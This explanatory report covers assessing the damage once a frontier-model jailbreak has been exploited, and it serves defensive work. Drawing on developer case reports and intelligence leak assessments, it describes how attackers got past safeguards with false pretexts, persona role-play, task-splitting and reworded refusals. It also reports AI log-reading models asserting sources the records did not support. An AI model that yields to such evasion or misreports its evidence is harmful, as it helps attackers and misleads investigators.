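# Estimating the damage after a frontier model jailbreak has been exploited

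## What has to be estimated after a jailbreak has been exploited?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers use safeguards to try to keep these models from helping with cyberattacks, weapons and other serious harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards. After someone who means harm has used one, the developer can ban the account and repair the safeguard, but neither step takes back what that person has already learned or built. A damage assessment is a structured estimate, made after the event, of the harm the jailbreak has led to and may still lead to. Its central question is what the person can do now that they could not do before.

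### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers put several safeguards around a model because each of them fails some of the time. Anthropic uses four for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block those they classify as dangerous. Access controls determine who can use a model. For example, Anthropic does not serve some countries, and it reserves a related, less restricted model for a small number of trusted partners. Finally, monitoring involves searching stored records for patterns of misuse and banning the accounts responsible. Google similarly protects Gemini with classifiers and protections inside the model, and it disables malicious accounts. Monitoring does not block requests as they are made, but it depends on the records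 that an assessor will later need.

A jailbreak can get past a classifier without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin": the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This causes needless refusals for ordinary users. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in this margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behavior, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

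Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ slightly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains, and narrow if it works for only one or a few prompts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies emphasizes the length of the task instead. His team looks for reusable recipes that carry a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, which is much harder than getting it to say something toxic once. His emphasis is more useful for damage assessment because most serious projects have many steps, and a threat actor whose jailbreak works on a single prompt may be stuck at the next.

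No developer has built a model that resists every jailbreak. Models learn from examples what to refuse, and CNAS points out that no model generalizes perfectly, so some harmful requests still get through. The balance between attack and defense also shifts quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on one set of defenses without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrow ones. In April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The existence of a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of damage. CNAS concludes that the degree of risk is what matters, and once a jailbreak has been exploited, that depends on who used it and what they got.

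### Severity, harm and capability gained

People discussing an incident often confuse severity, harm and capability gained. Severity is how much the jailbreak technique unblocks and how easily others could obtain and use it. A severity scale rates this whether or not anyone has exploited the jailbreak. The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, in which the US government restricted access to the model after researchers had reported a jailbreak, was about severity. Harm is what has happened to victims so far, such as stolen money or leaked records. Capability gained, usually called uplift, is the difference between what a threat actor can do with the jailbroken model and what the same actor could do without it.

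Even specialists conflate capability with harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of real cases, explains uplift both as a boost in capability and as the extra harm an actor caused by using AI. A group whose first weapon fails, for example, has hurt nobody but may still have learned how to build the second. The same publication also breaks uplift into speed, scale and depth. This is more helpful because a model can make an attacker much faster without teaching them anything new.

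The quantity of output is also not enough to estimate the damage. In one operation in the collection, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fabricated news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles that investigators found drew little visible response from real readers. The agency could publish on a scale that would otherwise need a large staff, but the effect on public opinion was probably slight.

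The share of the work that the AI performs is also a poor measure of damage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. Anthropic attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly thirty organizations but got into only a small number of them. In its 2026 collection, Anthropic states that "autonomy and harm are separate axes" and adds that humans directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions it found.

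A jailbreak can yield a large volume of output while adding little to what the attacker could have done without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a criminal jailbreaks a frontier model and over three weeks collects 20,000 lines of code, including a working tool for breaking into company networks. He uses the tool on a chain of dental clinics and steals patient records. The developer's logs show hundreds of answers that the safeguards should have blocked. An investigator then gives the same tasks to a free open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and has an equivalent tool by the evening. The jailbreak therefore gave the criminal little that he could not have had for free, and closing it will take little away from him, even though the harm to the patients is real and the technique may be severe. He still gained something, because the jailbreak saved him some time and he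 might never have managed to set up the free model.

In the opposite case, a skilled group has spent a year trying to break into one widely used product. It asks the jailbroken model a single question and receives eleven lines identifying a flaw that no other available model or tool can find (these figures are also invented). The group hasn't attacked anyone yet, and an investigator skimming the logs for volume would miss the exchange. But the group's gain is large, and it lasts until someone else discovers the flaw and the manufacturer repairs it.

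Real cases resemble the first version more often than one might expect. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, partly because its classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise found no evidence that its models had given threat actors novel offensive capabilities in the cyber operations it disrupted. Both findings are developers' judgments about their own products, not measurements. An attacker who does familiar things five times faster has gained no novel capability, so OpenAI's finding also doesn't rule out gains in speed and scale.

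The gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption nothing else could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. A jailbroken model that finds it today adds nothing, since every security scanner detects it. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the baseline (the tools, models, information and people the attacker could have used instead) has changed. An estimate of gain therefore needs a date and can become outdated.

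### Misuse cases and demonstrations

A search of the published record for the word "jailbreak" will miss much of the relevant evidence. Threat actors often use a false pretext, or split a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless, and developers have no settled name for either method. The attackers in the Chinese espionage campaign did both. Anthropic's public summary calls this jailbreaking. Anthropic's full report of the same title (2025) describes the same events as role-play and "social engineering", and never uses the word. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, records that the operators bypassed the model's guardrails.

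Other developers are no more consistent in what they call a jailbreak. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) counts false expert personas as "persona-driven jailbreaking". Elsewhere, Google classifies the same sort of behavior as social engineering when people posed as security researchers or as students in a hacking competition. In a case OpenAI reports, the model refused a Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malicious content, and the operator then asked for building blocks of code instead, which amounts to task-splitting.

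Some harmful use involves no jailbreak. A French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 collection got around the access controls for a month-long campaign by using stolen API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to reach the model. The biological classifier did little to stop two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it for known biological weapons and the researchers' compounds were new. An assessor would want to know the same things about these cases as about jailbreaks, so it makes sense to start from what the person obtained and classify the case later.

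Demonstrations by researchers involve no threat actor, so they don't show what a particular attacker already had or was able to do with a model's answers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety nonprofit FAR.AI tested what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Such estimates can help a developer decide what to fix.

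*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) includes both evidence of a weak safeguard and reports of exploitation. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the developer SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. This is strong evidence that the safeguard was weak, but it does not show that anyone who meant harm had gained anything. The article also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. That would be exploitation, but how much more the trained members can do than before is a separate and much harder question.

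Demonstrations can still help an assessor when an attacker's records survive only in part. If researchers have shown that the jailbreak works reliably across a whole domain, the assessor has some reason to suspect that the attacker received more than the surviving records contain.

### The chain of questions

An assessor has to answer six questions to estimate the capability gained from an incident. All six come up in one case from Anthropic's 2026 collection, in which a cell in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers.

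1. What did the threat actor ask for, and what did they receive? Log forensics, the reconstruction of events from stored records, supplies most of the answer. The cell had Claude write and review guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. A blocked request is evidence of what someone wanted, and only an answered one can have added to what they can do.

2. How much went unseen? A developer sees the use of its own models, and only for as long as its retention lasts, that is, the time for which it keeps the records. The cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had limited visibility into the wider weapons program.

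3. Did it work? The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since its members were back within hours to ask Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

4. Could they have managed without the model? The members already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it, and they built on an open-source autopilot that anyone can obtain. This suggests that they gained mainly software labor. How much that was worth depends on whether they could have found engineers elsewhere, and how soon.

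5. Who are they? Attribution runs from the account up to a possible state sponsor. Anthropic places the cell in northern Yemen and names no organization behind it. Identity matters because the same code is worth far more to people with rockets and somewhere to launch them than to a curious student.

6. What do they keep? Residual capability is what the threat actor can still do after losing access to the model. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the cell, but the cell had already built an offline simulation toolkit that does not depend on Claude, and no ban reaches that.

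An assessor will usually have to revisit these questions. If the model's answers turn out to be useless, the estimate drops towards zero whatever the attacker's alternatives were. If the cell turns out to belong to an established missile program, its members probably had other engineers to call on, and the assessor has to revise the estimate of what they could have done without the model. New logs from another developer may also change the assessment of what the cell received, even long after that question seemed settled.

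## How do intelligence agencies assess the damage from a leak?

Intelligence agencies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Arresting a spy or leaker doesn't bring the secrets back, and the agency still has to work out what its adversaries now know. The United States has written rules for this work, and enough of its assessments have become public that outsiders can compare some of their conclusions with what emerged later.

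### Directive 732

Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, has set the rules for US intelligence agencies since June 2014. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issued the directive and coordinates the agencies, still had it on its official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026. Agencies must carry out a damage assessment after any actual or suspected unauthorized disclosure of classified intelligence that may damage national security. They may also assess cases in which someone has lost, misused or altered such material.

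If leaked material came from one agency and affects no other, the head of that agency confirms this with the National Counterintelligence Executive and then conducts the damage assessment. Otherwise, all the affected agencies take part in a joint assessment, which the counterintelligence executive leads or facilitates. A later directive, *Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified National Security Information* (2017), gives that role to the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Every affected party reviews the draft for factual accuracy, and the assessors must not unduly interfere with a criminal investigation.

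An agency can also run an equity review, which is separate from a damage assessment and simpler. The reviewers establish what information the agency may have lost, who produced it, which departments have a stake (an "equity") in it and which operations the loss could affect. They offer no analysis or recommendations. Suppose a leaker copies a file about a listening post. An equity review would establish that one agency wrote the file, a second relied on the recordings and three operations depended on them. A damage assessment would also estimate whether an adversary has read the file and what it can now hide, and would recommend whether to move the listening post.

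A damage assessment has ten required elements, listed in the table below. One is an estimate of "actual or potential damage" to national security. The word "potential" matters in several of the later cases, because assessors can be right about a danger that never leads to harm.

### Aldrich Ames and the second spy

Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, and later for Russia, from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The CIA's director, R. James Woolsey, ordered a damage assessment the following month. In *Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey re Damage Assessment*, Woolsey (1994) split the work into two phases because of the coming trial. The first was an inventory of all the classified information to which Ames "may have had access", and the second was the damage assessment itself. The assessors soon had better evidence than his access, because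 Ames pleaded guilty that April and, according to a report of the U.S. Congress, admitted betraying "virtually all Soviet agents" he knew of.

In October 1995, Woolsey's successor described three kinds of damage in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (Deutch, 1995). Ames had exposed agents, whom the Soviets then executed. He had also revealed how the United States recruited and handled its agents, which made it harder to gather intelligence in other countries. And because the Soviets now knew who the agents were, they could use ones they controlled to pass selected information to Washington.

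The third kind of damage was the hardest to measure, because the assessors had to find out what the planted information had changed. In a memo from the time, the CIA team said it would check reports from the compromised sources for signs of tampering and then work with the people who had used those reports to determine the impact. According to Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, the CIA identified 95 reports that it had passed to policymakers without a proper warning. The information in 35 of them came from Soviet double agents, and the rest came from agents the CIA had some reason to suspect. Three of the 95 went to the president.

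Opinions differed widely on how much these reports mattered. Deutch put their effect on individual weapons programs between negligible and "measurable, but only on the margin". Senator Arlen Specter suggested that the false picture of Soviet strength may have cost billions of dollars in needless weapons, a suggestion intelligence officials dismissed. Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) recounts that Deutch also told Congress the tainted reporting "had a substantial role in shaping the debate". His two statements are compatible, since a report can influence a debate without changing what the Pentagon buys. Even though the assessors had the original reports and could question the people who read them, they could not settle how much the reports had mattered.

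Later evidence changed the explanation of the losses. In an earlier review, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General had traced the catastrophic loss of Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986 to Ames. In 2001, the FBI arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen. The Inspector General's 2003 report, *A Review of the FBI's Performance*, established that Hanssen had compromised many of the same sources and operations. In June 1985, Ames had told the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, about two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI, and Hanssen named the same two officers that October.

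So the investigators knew what they had lost but had found only one of the two causes. The overlap also matters for measuring what an adversary gains from a leak. Hanssen's betrayal of the two officers was as serious as Ames's, but the KGB had already known about them for four months, so Hanssen only confirmed what it knew.

### Chelsea Manning's disclosures

In 2010 WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning, a US Army private, had copied. Officials warned of dire consequences in the first days. But WBUR (2010) reported that Defense Secretary Robert Gates later wrote to Senator Carl Levin that the first review had not found that the documents exposed any sensitive intelligence sources or methods.

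A Pentagon task force completed a fuller assessment in June 2011, and BuzzFeed News obtained a redacted copy six years later. More than 20 federal agencies had reviewed, line by line, over 740,000 pages known or believed to be compromised. The task force had "high confidence" that the Iraq documents, which The Washington Times (2017) put at more than 400,000 records, would have no direct personal impact on current and former US leaders in Iraq. It expected no significant strategic impact from the more than 90,000 Afghanistan documents, but warned that they could cause "serious damage" to intelligence sources, informants and the Afghan population.

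The Iraq finding concerns only American leaders, the warning about Afghan informants is serious, and the government has redacted more than half of the report. BuzzFeed News therefore went too far when it summarized the report as finding that the leaks had done no real harm to US interests.

The task force did not assume the worst about material it couldn't read. WikiLeaks had also released an encrypted "insurance" file, and its founder, Julian Assange, threatened to publish the key. The task force judged that the file probably held only material it had already reviewed. Techdirt's *Secret Defense Dept. Report Shows Manning Leaks Did No Serious Damage* (2017) reports that the task force had moderate confidence in this judgment and based it on Assange's public statements. Those statements are rather thin evidence, because Assange had an obvious interest in what the government believed about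 the file.

When Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024, the judge noted that the government had indicated there was "no personal victim", and she inferred that the disclosures had caused no known physical injury, The Courier reported. The Justice Department nevertheless maintained that Assange had created a "grave and imminent risk" by naming sources, according to a statement quoted by the Free Speech Union. Both could be right, since informants may have been in real danger and escaped it, or come to harm that nobody traced to the leak. A finding that combines actual and potential damage is very hard to check later.

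### Edward Snowden and the worst-case assumption

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), left the country in May 2013 with a large number of classified files. The House Intelligence Committee later explained that his copying set off no alarms because his job included moving data between servers. The NSA could not be sure what he had taken. Barton Gellman, a journalist who received documents from Snowden, collected officials' descriptions of the count in an essay for The Century Foundation. Michael Flynn, who then ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and may have downloaded.

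In December 2013 a Defense Intelligence Agency task force called the scope of the knowledge compromised by Edward Snowden "staggering". Officials also considered whether he had compromised the networks that carry military commands. Six months later the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, said in an interview that Snowden seemed to have taken less than officials had feared (*Snowden's impact being reassessed*, Lawrence Journal-World). Analysts had reconstructed the files as they stood at the time, and the estimate of what he had probably downloaded fell from 1.77 million documents to about 1.5 million. Officials now thought their fear about military communications had probably been excessive. Clapper still called the damage "profound".

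The 15 percent drop in the count was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. By then newspapers had published about 300 documents, and officials believed journalists had about 200,000 more. The officials did not know where the rest were, or whether any foreign government had read them.

The Defense Department handled this gap by reviewing all 1.5 million documents "out of an abundance of caution", to find the maximum possible damage. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset, starting with the documents the press had published, which were less than 0.1% of the total. Their method gives something closer to a lower limit on the damage, because a foreign service that had obtained unpublished files would have good reason to keep that secret. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that the full scope of the damage was still unknown.

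The committee also complained that the agencies' version did not assess whether Snowden was a foreign agent or recommend any security improvements. Directive 732, which was already in force, requires assessors to identify any foreign involvement and, when appropriate, to make recommendations. The agencies seem to have left out parts of their own template in one of the largest cases since the directive took effect.

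Outsiders can't check much of this. The committee wrote that even the published documents had caused "massive damage", but the supporting examples are almost entirely redacted. In *How Much Harm Did Snowden Do?*, Rosenzweig (2014) doubted that anyone outside the intelligence agencies could judge the harm fairly, and suspected that insiders might struggle too, for the opposite reasons.

A theft from the CIA is a closer parallel to a jailbreak because the thief took working tools. In spring 2016 an employee stole files from the unit that builds the agency's hacking software, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated the loss at 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. The task force could not narrow this roughly 190-fold range because nobody had monitored what users did on the unit's network.

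The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the final versions of the tools, rather than assuming the worst case. It gave three reasons: the folder was better protected than the rest, its size of several terabytes made it harder to copy, and WikiLeaks had published older material even though the folder held newer versions that were easier to use. This reasoning is better than the reasoning about Assange's insurance file because it rests on facts about the system and on what the recipient did, and others can examine each step.

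It is therefore sensible for an agency to assume the worst when deciding what to protect, for example by changing a code that may have leaked without waiting for proof. But the worst-case assumption has a poor record as an estimate of damage. Officials lowered their worst case for Snowden within about a year, and they never established how many of the remaining 1.5 million documents any adversary had seen. The equivalent after a jailbreak would be to assume that the attacker received everything the jailbreak could unblock. This may be a tolerable upper limit for a narrow jailbreak, but for a universal one it includes help with an enormous range of projects, most of which the attacker never had the time, interest or equipment to pursue.

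### Applying the directive to a jailbreak

The left column of the table paraphrases the ten elements of Directive 732. The other two columns adapt them to jailbreaks and have no official standing.

| The directive requires | Counterpart after a jailbreak | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Identification of the compromised intelligence, including sources, methods and activities | The answers and code the attacker received, and the actions the model took | Needs adapting: no list of the material exists before the incident |
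| (b) The circumstances of the compromise | Which accounts the attacker used, when, and which safeguards failed | Unchanged |
| (c) The impact, including classification level, amount, duration, agencies affected and lifetime of the programs involved | How dangerous the answers were, how long access lasted, and how long the answers will stay useful | Needs adapting: the answers have no classification level, and their amount is a poor guide |
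| (d) An estimate of actual or potential damage to national security | Harm to victims so far, and the capability the attacker gained | Fails as written: it lacks a comparison with what the attacker could have done anyway |
| (e) Foreign involvement, tradecraft and targeting | Who the attacker is, including criminals and lone individuals, and how they work | Needs adapting: the assessor often starts with only an account |
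| (f) Systemic weaknesses that made the compromise easier | Gaps in classifiers, access controls, monitoring and record-keeping | Unchanged |
| (g) The likelihood and consequences of further disclosure | Spread of the answers, and spread of the jailbreak itself | Needs adapting: two different things can spread |
| (h) Where more damage may occur without corrective action | What the attacker can still do, and which targets remain exposed | Unchanged |
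| (i) Recommendations to prevent a repeat | Repairs to safeguards and changes to monitoring | Unchanged |
| (j) A summary for use in future cases | A summary that other developers and governments can use | Unchanged |

The elements that carry over unchanged mostly concern how the compromise happened and how to prevent another one, while those that need adapting concern what the attacker got and what it was worth.

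A leak involves a finite set of documents. The Defense Department could review all 1.5 million in Snowden's case because it still had the originals. A model has no comparable archive of answers, since it composes each one on request and may answer the same question differently the next time. If the developer has deleted the record of an exchange, an assessor can ask the model the same thing again and learn what sort of help it gives, but not exactly what the attacker received. A complete log is better evidence than Snowden's assessors had, because it contains every word of the answers, while they often knew only that he had accessed a file.

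Unlike a leaked document, a model can also act, so an inventory of the Chinese espionage campaign, for example, has to include the systems Claude entered and the data it took. Some of the evidence is on the victims' computers.

Leaked documents also come with a grade. Under the US classification system, "Top Secret" means that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage", while "Secret" means "serious damage". Someone who knew the subject chose the grade before the leak, so assessors have a rough starting point for each file. A jailbroken model's answers have no such grade, so specialists have to read them and judge both whether they are correct and whether they are dangerous.

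The analogy fails most seriously on ownership. A government that loses a secret can usually presume that its adversary didn't already have it, so the government's loss is a fair guide to the adversary's gain. Hanssen's case is an exception, which came to light only after a second spy was arrested. A developer can't safely presume the same about jailbroken output, because it loses no secret and the attacker may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Element (d) therefore needs a comparison with the attacker's baseline, which the directive doesn't mention because its drafters rarely needed one.

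An equity review is still useful in a modified form. Jailbroken output has no originating agency, but other people may have a large stake in it. If the model has found a flaw in a company's product, that company needs to know at once, and so do the organizations on an attacker's target list. A quick review of who is exposed could come well before estimating what the attacker gained, as Woolsey ordered an inventory before the full assessment.

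Further spread is more complicated after a jailbreak than after a leak, because the attacker can pass on both the model's answers and the jailbreak itself, which lets other people obtain their own answers. The developer can stop the jailbreak from working on that model by repairing the safeguard, but cannot recall the answers, just as an agency cannot make a published document secret again. The risks from the answers and from the jailbreak need separate estimates because they end at different times.

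Finally, the main records of a jailbreak belong to a private company, and a government assessor sees what the company chooses to share or what the law compels it to hand over. In the Ames case, Woolsey could direct that the assessment team have "complete access" to whatever material its leader considered necessary. The company also has a stake in the result because its own safeguards failed, although the CIA was in much the same position when it assessed the theft of its hacking tools.

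The CIA's task force also admitted that it might never have noticed that theft if the tools had gone to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks. Most people who exploit a jailbreak have no reason to publish what they obtained. The directive's rule that suspicion is enough to start an assessment may therefore be even more useful for jailbreaks than for leaks.

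## How do a developer's logs show what the attacker received?

A developer's logs can contain everything the attacker typed and the model sent back. But the relevant exchanges are mixed in with millions of ordinary ones, often under several accounts, and many look harmless until someone reads them together. An investigator has to find these exchanges, put them in order and separate what the attacker asked for from what the model provided.

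### Finding the attacker's sessions

An investigation usually starts with one suspicious item. Anthropic opened a case in May 2026 because its biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. Other cases in its 2026 collection began with tips, one from OpenAI and one from a project that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

The investigator first has to preserve the records before routine deletion removes them, and needs more than the text of the conversation. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recommends also keeping the model's tool calls (instructions to other software, such as a command to scan a network) and their results in their original form, the order of events, and the table that links each label the model used to a particular record. It also makes sense to note the exact version of the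 model and its safeguards, because a later test on a newer version may produce different answers.

The investigator then searches the rest of the developer's traffic for the same technique, since other people may be using it. The search is easier when an operator's requests follow a fixed pattern. One operator in Bangladesh ran a program that requested fabricated news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions, which few ordinary users would do. A match shows that two sessions used the same method, but not that one person was behind both or that both did harm. For example, an operator in Kenya used the same template, word for word, for political posts that posed as grassroots opinion and for advertising retail brands.

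An investigator linking accounts to an attacker can include too few or too many. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts, so an investigator who stopped at one would have missed most of the operation. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing a drone swarm, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary work. Counting everything the nine accounts received would overstate the help with weapons. One account can also conceal many people. An account used to produce a grant application on poxviruses was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. And when an attacker uses a stolen API key, the activity appears under the name of the customer it was stolen from.

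Payment details, network addresses and shared servers help to link accounts. If the attacker varies these, the investigator can compare behavior instead. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tested this on synthetic data in which simulated attackers spread related attacks over AI agents that different teams run within one organization. They mixed the attacks with harmless traffic and scored pairs of sessions for similarity. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a pair from the same campaign scores higher than a pair from different campaigns, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tool-use patterns alone reached 0.78, prompt style alone 0.71 and timing alone 0.56. Tool use and style together reached 0.82.

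The combined score fell to 0.60 in a harder test, in which each attacker wrote in more than one style and different attackers shared a style. Style alone fell to 0.27, well below chance, because it matched the wrong people. Tool use was the most reliable signal, at 0.69. Similar writing is therefore weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same attacker, and similar working habits are somewhat better evidence. The simulated attackers planted hidden instructions for other people's agents instead of jailbreaking a model from their own accounts, so the figures may not apply exactly to jailbreaks. Park and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which sessions an analyst should read side by side, not to trigger automatic action.

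### Reconstructing what the attacker received

After linking the accounts, the investigator sorts the sessions by time and follows each task from request to result. The attacker's own files can sometimes show how the sessions fit together, because their contents enter the log when the model reads them. For example, a Chinese-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's collection saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume where the last had stopped.

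Logs are harder to interpret when an attacker splits a task across sessions or accounts. One Iranian operator building tools to spy on people inside Iran spread the work over free accounts in 16 separate organizations. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller pieces and asked for them later. To piece together such a task, an investigator can look for things that recur across sessions, such as file names, server addresses, or code that the model wrote in one session and the attacker pasted into another.

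It also helps to list the parts the finished product would need and mark which ones the model supplied. Suppose a tool for stealing passwords needs five components and the logs contain working versions of three. The investigator can report that the model supplied those three, but not that it built the tool, because the other two may have come from a different model, or the attacker may never have had them.

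An explicit statement of purpose is stronger evidence than many suggestive fragments, because someone who expects to find a weapon can find its parts in a lot of ordinary engineering. In a case involving procurement for Russian defense customers, each request for a price quote or a tender document looked mundane, but the operator's briefings to their director explicitly described the work as a way around European trade controls.

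The investigator next marks each request as answered, partly answered or blocked. Refusals need following up because attackers often try again. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for suppressing unrest, but the operator reworded the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. An investigator who only counted refusals would have recorded this as a success for the safeguards. An attacker may also get an answer to a blocked request elsewhere. The platform behind the chikungunya application, for example, had a mechanism for sending another developer's model the prompts that Claude would refuse.

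A developer needs to read the model's answers to learn what the attacker received, because counting topics doesn't show this. For a Chinese project on electronic warfare, Anthropic counted how often the recovered conversations mentioned various weapons systems. It cautioned that these counts reflect the actor's focus, not the capabilities the actor achieved.

Finally, the investigator lists the tools the model operated. If the model only wrote an attack script, the investigator can't tell from its answer whether anyone ran it. If the model ran the script itself, the log contains the command and its result. But this result may come from a system the attacker controls. For example, the company behind an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia had dashboards showing millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures because the company's own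 tools had generated them.

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the user asked for and what material they supplied | That the user's stated identity or purpose is true |
| Answers | The exact text or code the model returned | That the answer was correct, or that the user understood or used it |
| Tool calls and results | Which commands the model issued and what came back | That a result is genuine, or what happened later on other systems |
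| Classifier scores | How a safeguard rated an exchange at the time | That a flagged exchange was dangerous or an unflagged one safe |
| Account and payment data | Which accounts share a card, a network address or contact details | Who was at the keyboard, since people share, resell and steal accounts |
| Timing | The order of requests and the length of each session | Why the user paused, or whether two sessions with a similar rhythm have the same author |

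Sometimes an investigation has to start with a victim who has seen an AI agent do damage but doesn't know who controls it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that there is no technical link between what outsiders observe and the developer's logs, and proposes a protocol for tracing an agent to its operator. Without such a link, a developer may have a full record of an attack but never connect it to the harm.

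### Using AI to read the logs

Logs are often too long to read by hand, so investigators use AI models to search, summarize and sort them. In one network of fake dating apps, Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Reading a few exchanges would not have exposed the scheme, because the setup looked like an ordinary companion service and no single conversation showed how the operators deceived and charged their users.

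These models' reports can include claims that the records don't support. Yun and colleagues demonstrated this with 64 saved actions from AI agents in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3" as its source. The log shows that the number appeared in the bill. An investigator can't confirm that the agent cited the bill, even if it seems likely, without the table that identifies "in-3" as the bill.

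In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on this table. When the researchers withheld it, the correct response was to report that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source anyway in 26 of the 28 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 21. But Sonnet located the values correctly in all 64 cases, and 22 of its 26 unsupported assertions matched the full record.

These lucky guesses are still a problem for a damage assessment, because readers of the report can't distinguish them from findings. Checking one AI model against the other would not have solved this, because in 11 cases both made the same correct but unsupported assertion. Restoring the table cut the unsupported assertions to four for Sonnet and five for Luna. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors with or without the table.

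The experiment was small, and a simple program could answer its questions. No such program can judge whether malware would work. A sensible approach would be to have an AI model find the important passages, an ordinary program check that each one appears in the logs and comes from an answer instead of a prompt, and a specialist judge how useful it is. Every finding should point to the record behind it so a later reviewer can repeat the check.

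AI models that read logs can also miss connections between sessions. Park and colleagues had models sort sessions into campaigns, working in batches because there were too many sessions to process at once. The models did no better than chance because sessions from the same campaign were in different batches. An attacker who splits a task across many accounts may benefit from the same weakness.

### Mapping the activity onto MITRE ATT&CK

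Once investigators know what the model did, they need a common vocabulary to compare cases. The standard one for cyberattacks is MITRE ATT&CK, which distinguishes tactics (an attacker's goals at each stage) from techniques (ways of reaching them). For example, "lateral movement" is the tactic of getting from one computer in a network to others, and logging in through a remote-access service is one technique for it. Each technique has a number, so two companies can tell that they have seen the same method without exchanging transcripts.

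The largest published study of this kind, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose them from a larger group that Anthropic investigated and banned in that period, because their records were detailed enough to map. For each account, they summarized the activity, extracted the methods described in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This yielded 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

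The observations average about 17 per account, and the median account used 16 techniques. Each observation therefore probably means that an account used a technique at least once, however many times it did so. The data are a good guide to the range of what attackers did with Claude, but they don't reliably show how much attackers received.

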